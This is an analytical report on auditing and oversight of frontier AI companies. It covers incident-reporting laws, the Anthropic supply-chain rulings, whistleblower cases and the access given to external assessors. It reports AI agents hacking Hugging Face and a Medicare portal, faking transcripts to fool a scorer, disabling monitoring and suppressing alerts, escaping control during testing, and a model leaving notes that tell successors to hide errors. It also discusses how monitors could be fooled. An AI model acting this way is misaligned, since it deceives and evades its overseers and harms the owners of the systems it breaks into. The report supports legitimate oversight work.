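OpenAI's remedy for a violation is to end the contract, but it would have to recognise the violation and be willing to lose the customer. The published excerpts don't provide for an outside auditor, so the public would learn of a violation only if OpenAI, the department or an employee disclosed it.

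### The courts, and a list of contractors

The department carried out its threat on 3 March by barring Anthropic's products under two federal laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled against the use of one of the laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the use of the other law by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns an "adversary", while the other covers risks from "any person".

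By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence that, at one agency, Claude had turned down researchers' questions and Anthropic had objected to a planned operation as a breach of its terms. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

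The refusals and the objection show that a restriction can take effect without an audit. The refusals came from the model's training. The objection must have depended on somebody telling Anthropic about the operation, because the company could not see the system. The court treated both as signs of risk, which gives a developer that sells to the department a reason not to object, and officials a reason not to tell the developer about operations.

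MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Defense Department has stopped using Anthropic's products. Earlier in the year, according to Mondaq, the department asked contractors to certify that they weren't using them either. A contractor may sign in good faith without knowing that a supplier's tool sends requests to Claude. The department could look for such undisclosed use by checking the certificates against the contractors' bills and network traffic.

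Even a match would not prove a violation. Anthropic argued in February that a designation under the law at issue in California could cover only work on the department's contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. Mondaq likewise describes the surviving order as covering the department's contracts, and notes that contractors need not remove the products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A log of requests to Anthropic's servers would show that a contractor used Claude, but the auditor would need time sheets or project codes to tell which customer the work was for.

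## Incident reports and disclosures by employees

Bills and network logs help only if an auditor looks at them. Several governments now require AI companies to report serious incidents themselves, and some laws protect employees who disclose them when the company does not. But the duty to report also rarely applies, and outsiders cannot tell a company that breaks it from one with nothing to report.

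### The parts of a reporting duty

California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks. It also requires any "frontier developer", a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, to report "critical safety incidents" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The developer judges whether such an incident has happened, and has 15 days from discovering one to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

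The report has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
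- A model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

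New York and Illinois have copied most of these definitions but set shorter deadlines. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the version the state's governor signed in March 2026. Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The table also covers the European Union's AI Act.

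| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
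| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

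The EU requires companies to report a much wider range of incidents. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims. A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines for a first report, including two days for a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. However, the AI Act exempts research on models that a company has not yet put on the market, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to report many incidents that happen during testing.

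As of December 2026, New York and Illinois are still preparing. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law. A company that fails to register when required may face enforcement action, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how that would work.

### How an incident can go unreported

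The reporting triggers exclude most of the incidents that have alarmed people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody died and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only the clause about deceiving the developer could apply. Some agents did fake their transcripts, but they were trying to fool a test's scorer, and it is debatable whether that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI published the incident even though it may not have been required to report it.

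OpenAI disclosed a closer match in October, when it reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The public can't find out whether OpenAI also reported this to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Illinois has the same exemption, and so does New York, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

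The developer need not write anything down when it decides that an event does not qualify as a reportable incident. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to prepare a memorandum on whether the law covers them, including their computing assumptions and revenue. A similar note on each rejected event would let an auditor re-examine the decision.

Companies can also delay reporting deadlines. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which could mean the day a company learns of the event or the day it concludes that the event qualifies. On the second reading, a long internal debate postpones the deadline. OpenAI's Critical rule similarly depends on when the company reaches a firm conclusion. A deadline that runs from "reasonable belief" is harder to delay because it depends on the facts the company has. But neither deadline starts to run if nobody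 looks for incidents, so a reporting duty on its own gives companies a reason to read fewer of their monitors' flags.

California requires an incident report to give the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an official can't tell from the required contents whether the report is late. New York may be able to fix this without a new statute because its regulator can write rules, including rules on what companies report after an incident. California's agencies can only recommend changes to the definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

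A report may also stay with the office that receives it. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but it has no duty to warn the victim. It must review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. It will publish a yearly summary without names from 2027, and New York will start publishing one in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. If California's first summary contains no incidents, readers will not know whether any occurred.

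The penalty for not reporting is small and doesn't apply to everyone. Smaller frontier developers have to report, but none of the three states sets a fine for those that don't. For large developers, the inspection formula from the earlier section gives a rough estimate of how much a fine deters. With the first section's 2.3% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters a company from staying silent only if it gains less than about $23,500 by doing so. Bad publicity after a cover-up would also hurt the company, probably much more than the fine.

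SB 53 also has a gap for federal work. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. A contract like the Defense Department's could therefore limit what a developer has to report.

Large developers could be required to state regularly that they know of no unreported incidents. SB 53 already makes them send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The state can see when a scheduled summary is missing, but not when an incident report is. If each summary also had to say that the company knew of no unreported incidents, a company that hid one would have to make a false statement, which SB 53 punishes unless the company made it reasonably and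 in good faith. An auditor could then check that the reports are complete by starting from the company's internal security tickets and looking for the matching report or the written reason for not filing one.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented delay so far happened in Australia. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. On 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in Canberra, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

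After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past runs. It had recorded the incident by 12 August, during that review. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records.

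The delay is usually counted as 84 days, with 55 days before OpenAI recorded the incident and 29 after. The table shows when each deadline would have passed if the law had been in force and covered the incident, with 12 August as the date of discovery. OpenAI's email is treated as a report, although it went to Australia and not to any of these regulators.

| Clock | Deadline | Delay past the deadline by 10 September |
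|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours from reasonable belief | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU code of practice, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 24 days |
| California, 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 14 days |
| A 15-day clock that started with the breach itself | 3 July | 69 days |

Probably none of these reporting deadlines applied. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's law was in force and covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, but only if the harm reaches 50 serious casualties or $1 billion. Nobody has reported that this agent deceived OpenAI. The EU duty might not have covered an internal model or an incident in Australia. OpenAI may therefore have waited 29 days without breaking any of these four laws, though its conduct may still have broken Australian law.

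OpenAI said it meant to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company concedes that it should have passed on its early findings. The American laws address this problem by letting a developer file a short first report and amend it later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the delay and promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

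OpenAI also sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. If a law sets a reporting deadline for companies but names no staffed contact point to receive reports, the resulting delay can be as long as one caused by a slow company.

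Almost all of this detail became public because a senator asked for the documents and the government released nearly 100 pages. If OpenAI had reported to California instead, the report would have been exempt from public records requests.

### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Press accounts describe two claims, neither based on SB 53's duty to report. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large.

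Bonta calls the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 known incidents. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the complaint attributes this number to OpenAI, which allegedly admitted to state lawyers that agents had escaped its control on more than 80 occasions while it was testing them. Not every one of these is a confirmed cyberattack, and OpenAI may not have had to report any of them to the state, because under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury or if the event meets one of the law's other definitions.

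Such a list contains cases that came close to triggering the rule. An auditor could read all 80 in a few weeks and decide again which ones qualified.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with Bonta's office. In October, after the office served an investigative subpoena, he had said OpenAI was reviewing model activity more broadly and had notified the affected organisations.

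His complaint has some merit when applied to the number 80. OpenAI found many of its incidents by searching old records, and a competitor that had searched less would have a shorter list. But the suit also concerns what OpenAI told people about its safety and whether its testing was reckless, and a competitor's failings would not rebut either claim. Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. No court has ruled on any of this.

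California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits gained through the alleged misconduct and impose $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant, less than SB 53's maximum for a single unreported incident. A court might count far more violations, and the order on profits could be much larger. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) also mentions a different kind of reporting case, in which British Columbia alleges that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by the person who later carried out a mass school shooting.

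### Legal protection for employees

Employees can report what a company does not disclose. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a policy or contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

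The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who discovers a violation has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also applies only to disclosures made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside evaluators such as METR, or a foreign government whose website an AI agent has broken into.

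Within those limits the law is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reports a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An auditor could use the dated records of these updates to learn when the company first heard of a problem.

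Reports of rare events are hard to keep anonymous, because few people know about the events. If only the safety officer and two engineers know that a run went ahead without approval, the company can easily guess who reported it.

Illinois has similar protections, and the bill also extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to disclosures of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). As passed by the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appears to cite the wrong section. It exempts employees' reports "under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20. Wiley's summary of New York's law mentions no special protection for employees, although the state's attorney general has encouraged AI workers to come forward, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes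 First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

A document that proves a violation may also contain a company's legitimate secrets, such as security flaws, customers' data or training methods. SB 53 lets companies restrict disclosures it does not protect. An employee who removes these details before sharing the document may still break a company policy, and may also remove information an investigator needs.

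### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 8 October 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

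Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that all three researchers denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

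OpenAI answered the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it claimed that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also promised to go ahead with outside assessors. It did not specify what the three had done, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted, and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

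The two accounts are partly compatible. The researchers may have violated OpenAI's policy by sharing information with an outside group, and managers may also have been tired of their warnings. Outsiders cannot weigh these explanations without knowing what information was involved and who received it.

SB 53 would not protect Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for sharing information with METR, because METR is a private nonprofit. The law might protect his warnings inside the company, if he gave them to somebody with authority over him and had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a specific danger of catastrophe or a violation. If he could show that those warnings contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him regardless. That claim would be easier to check if companies had to give safety staff a written reason for dismissal and keep a copy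 for the attorney general. Such a rule would also protect a company that had a good reason.

Whatever their cause, the dismissals may discourage other employees from reporting violations. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that each employee who knows of a violation has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If fear of dismissal halves each employee's chance, the total falls to 40%. If only three know, it falls from 14% to 7%. Real employees are not independent, since they talk to each other and fear the same managers. Under these assumptions, though, even three employees who fear dismissal are about three times as likely to expose the violation as the first section's audit, which has a 2.3% chance.

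### What only an insider can reveal

Sampling cannot detect violations when every record looks correct. Suppose the safety officer at the invented company approves five runs the day after they happen and has a colleague log earlier times. The auditor reads the records of all 200 covered runs, finds 200 approvals with plausible times and reports no violations. Only the officer and the colleague know that five entries are false.

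An insider can also report that something was not done. If a manager has told staff not to ask whether modified copies of the unguarded model need approval, an auditor has no decision to re-examine, but the staff know about the instruction. Similarly, if a team tested a model half-heartedly so that it would stay below a threshold, the scores are real and the paperwork is complete, but someone on the team knows that the team could have tried harder.

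Insiders are the best source on when a company learned of an incident. The reporting deadline can depend on a remark made at a meeting weeks before anyone opened a ticket, and no completeness test will find a remark that nobody wrote down. Insiders can also say whether a use was intentional, which matters under rules such as OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department, whose added clause bans only intentional surveillance.

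Employees can't report what they haven't seen. OpenAI says it found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed old runs, so there was probably no one who could have reported it in June. An employee may also see only part of a decision and misunderstand it, or may have a grudge. Because people choose what to report, an auditor can't use the number of tips to estimate how often violations happen.

A tip is most useful for showing the auditor where to look. If somebody says that the false log entries all come from one week in March and one customer's account, the auditor can compare a few dozen entries with the server's own record of when each was made, instead of choosing which of ten million runs to check. Auditors will find it difficult to get such tips if the terms of the audit restrict private conversations with staff.

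## What auditors are allowed to see and to publish

At OpenAI, Apollo Research's assessors may discuss confidential matters only with employees the company has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who wanted to tell them about a false log entry would therefore come to the company's attention first. Terms like these determine which records and people auditors can reach and how much of their findings the public can read.

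### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines its systems, internal processes and risks as a whole.

The January 2026 paper that introduced the AAL scale describes AAL-1 as the best existing practice at the time and recommends it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

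The table applies the levels to two violations from earlier sections. In one, engineers hide five unapproved runs under a false version label. In the other, the safety officer approves runs late and has a colleague log earlier times. The last two columns are inferences from the descriptions of the levels.

| Level | Evidence | Hidden runs | Falsified approval times |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company supplies, mostly about one system | Missed if the company's list omits them | Missed |
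| AAL-2 | More non-public material, fewer unchecked statements, risks across the company | Found if the auditor gets an independent record, such as the key log | Probably missed unless an employee speaks up |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Probably found | Possibly found |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Found if significant | Found if significant |

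Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to records of computing time, governance records and staff interviews, with more access at higher assurance levels. With the computing records, an auditor could use the chip-hours test described earlier to look for undisclosed training runs. But an AAL-2 auditor would still depend partly on the company for those records and could not rule out falsification.

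Even at AAL-4, the auditor would have to judge whether five unapproved runs among ten million are "materially significant". They may well be if the model can break into computers, though an accountant used to tolerating a few missing signatures might disagree.

### How METR assessed four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whether AI agents inside companies could escape human control. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR describes the procedure in some detail:

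1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could leave the exercise without public notice.
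4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but they could not block it.

METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

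If companies have the right to leave an assessment silently, readers can't see who left, and the published results can mislead them. Suppose ten companies start an assessment, the assessor finds a serious problem at three, and two of those three leave. The published report would cover eight companies, one of them with a serious problem, so readers would see a rate of 13% when the rate among all ten was 30%.

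Outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company started METR's exercise and left. For example, the report does not mention xAI. METR may never have asked xAI to take part, or xAI may have declined or withdrawn.

This uncertainty affects some of METR's conclusions more than others. METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Selection is unlikely to have exaggerated that danger, because the four companies stayed when they could have left. METR also found that agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust. That finding covers only the four companies, because a company with unusually weak defences would have had the most reason to leave.

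A company can also gain leverage from an exit option that it never uses. METR writes that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this influenced its offer of a silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. As a result, readers don't learn which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

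METR deserves credit for publishing these concessions. It could remove the main uncertainty by naming the participants on the first day, but some companies might then refuse to take part. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. By then, Anthropic had let in a team from METR and made more limited arrangements with others. The table lists the main arrangements.

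| Assessor | Company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of the monitors to follow | Its findings, according to OpenAI |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misalignment | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
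| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Lessons and findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Less than METR |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |

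Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, their access covers agreed claims and specific models and periods. They can see relevant code, data and records of training runs, and can question intermediate versions of a model. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names.

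Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff switched off a monitor for a weekend. Under the attestation rule from the first section, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the monitor's logs show the gap. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to attest and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that Apollo had heard something relevant, but they wouldn't know what it was.

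Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest terms for auditor access. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

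Transluce can also take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. But Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, however serious they are.

METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within the selected training run. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers find faults in training. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

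Anthropic gives METR broader access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks, and that Anthropic decided in advance which categories of redaction are permitted.

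METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture when the stakes justify it. The exclusion of customer data can limit audits of deployment rules. The runs covered by the invented approval rule belong to customers, so an assessor under these terms could probably check the approval log and the list of runs but could not read what a customer did with the unguarded model.

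METR's position at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it. Apollo has deep access to some parts of OpenAI, but a company-wide view is harder to get when the company chooses the models, periods and contacts.

A dispute about that scope became public in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's research head, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that talks were continuing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

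Neither side has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Chen's list is compatible with Meinke's complaint because the largest training run is still only one part of one model's training. The disagreement may partly be about timing, since Apollo planned to study training first and internal use later, and OpenAI could still extend the access before Apollo reaches that stage.

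### Testing a claim about internal use

Apollo is supposed to assess the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". Subversion here means that a model undermines the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned or under control. Apollo could refute the claim by finding one attempt, but could not fully prove it by checking a sample of internal use.

The auditor first has to know which models and dates the claim covers and what counts as an attempt to escape oversight. OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. That may refute the claim, unless those agents fall outside the agreed models or period, or suppressed the alerts without trying to escape oversight. According to UA.News, OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its later versions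 to hide errors. Training would not count as internal use, although the behaviour is much the same.

The audit population should be every transcript of every internal run by the named models in the agreed period, including those that no monitor read. Auditors could test whether the set is complete by comparing it with computing records to find runs that have no transcript.

If a company had two million such transcripts, six people who did nothing but read 40 each a day for four months would get through about 20,000 of them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports a similar objection about METR's team at Anthropic from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

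A monitor can read everything but will miss some attempts. If it catches each attempt with probability r, its chance of missing all k attempts is (1 − r)^k. The table gives the largest k for which that chance is at least 5%, so it shows how many attempts could remain after a search that found none. The table assumes that people recognise every attempt they read.

| Evidence, with no attempt found | Attempts that could remain |
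|---|---|
| Six people read 20,000 of 2 million transcripts at random | About 300 |
| A monitor that catches 50% of attempts reads all 2 million, and people read every flag | 4 |
| A monitor that catches 90% of attempts reads all 2 million, and people read every flag | 1 |
| People read past flags from a monitor whose catch rate nobody knows | No limit |

The limits of 4 and 1 also assume that the monitor's chances of catching different attempts are independent. A model that had found a way to fool the monitor could use it every time, and then neither limit would hold. A lack of detected attempts is therefore little evidence of safety unless Apollo can also establish another of its four claims, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

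OpenAI's published list for the first stage of Apollo's work includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, but not the full set of internal transcripts. This access is closest to the last row of the table. Apollo plans to cover internal deployment in its second report, and would need much broader access to do it well. If OpenAI kept to the scope that Meinke describes, Apollo would have no sample of internal use.

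The other three assessors could not fill the gap under their current terms. METR's transcripts at OpenAI and Transluce's transcripts come from training and tests, and Goodfire studies models in training. But METR has preliminarily agreed with OpenAI to test the company's monitors, which could provide the missing catch rate.

The evidence in the third row would support a more modest claim. The company could say that between two dates, a monitor that caught 90% of planted attempts checked every transcript from two named models, and that staff who reviewed every flag found no attempts. Readers would still have to trust that the planted attempts resembled real ones.

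Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and the software around them change. They propose that findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Permission to see information is separate from permission to publish it, as METR's first long assessment at Anthropic showed. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

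METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise it. METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see it can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

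Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. That is a serious reason, but a company would also want to hide the same evidence for commercial advantage, and only METR and Anthropic can see which motive fits which redaction.

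METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The list shows readers which conclusions rest on material they haven't seen, though it doesn't allow anyone to repeat the analysis.

METR was also able to publish a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR had in effect reconsidered whether a trigger applied, using a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. Reviewers of OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.3-Codex had no private report or unpublished data to work from.

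### Security, confidentiality and missing standards

Companies have reasons for limiting what auditors see as well as what they publish. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Clubic reports that Anthropic is particularly concerned about model architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

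Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and consumed a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. An evaluator with deep access to several AI companies would be a more attractive target.

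Companies can reduce this danger while still letting evaluators see the evidence. Apollo's assessors work on OpenAI's equipment, and Anthropic's arrangement prevents METR's other researchers from seeing what the embedded team sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise what the company won't share. A summary adds another way to miss a violation, because the auditor can find only what the AI system included.

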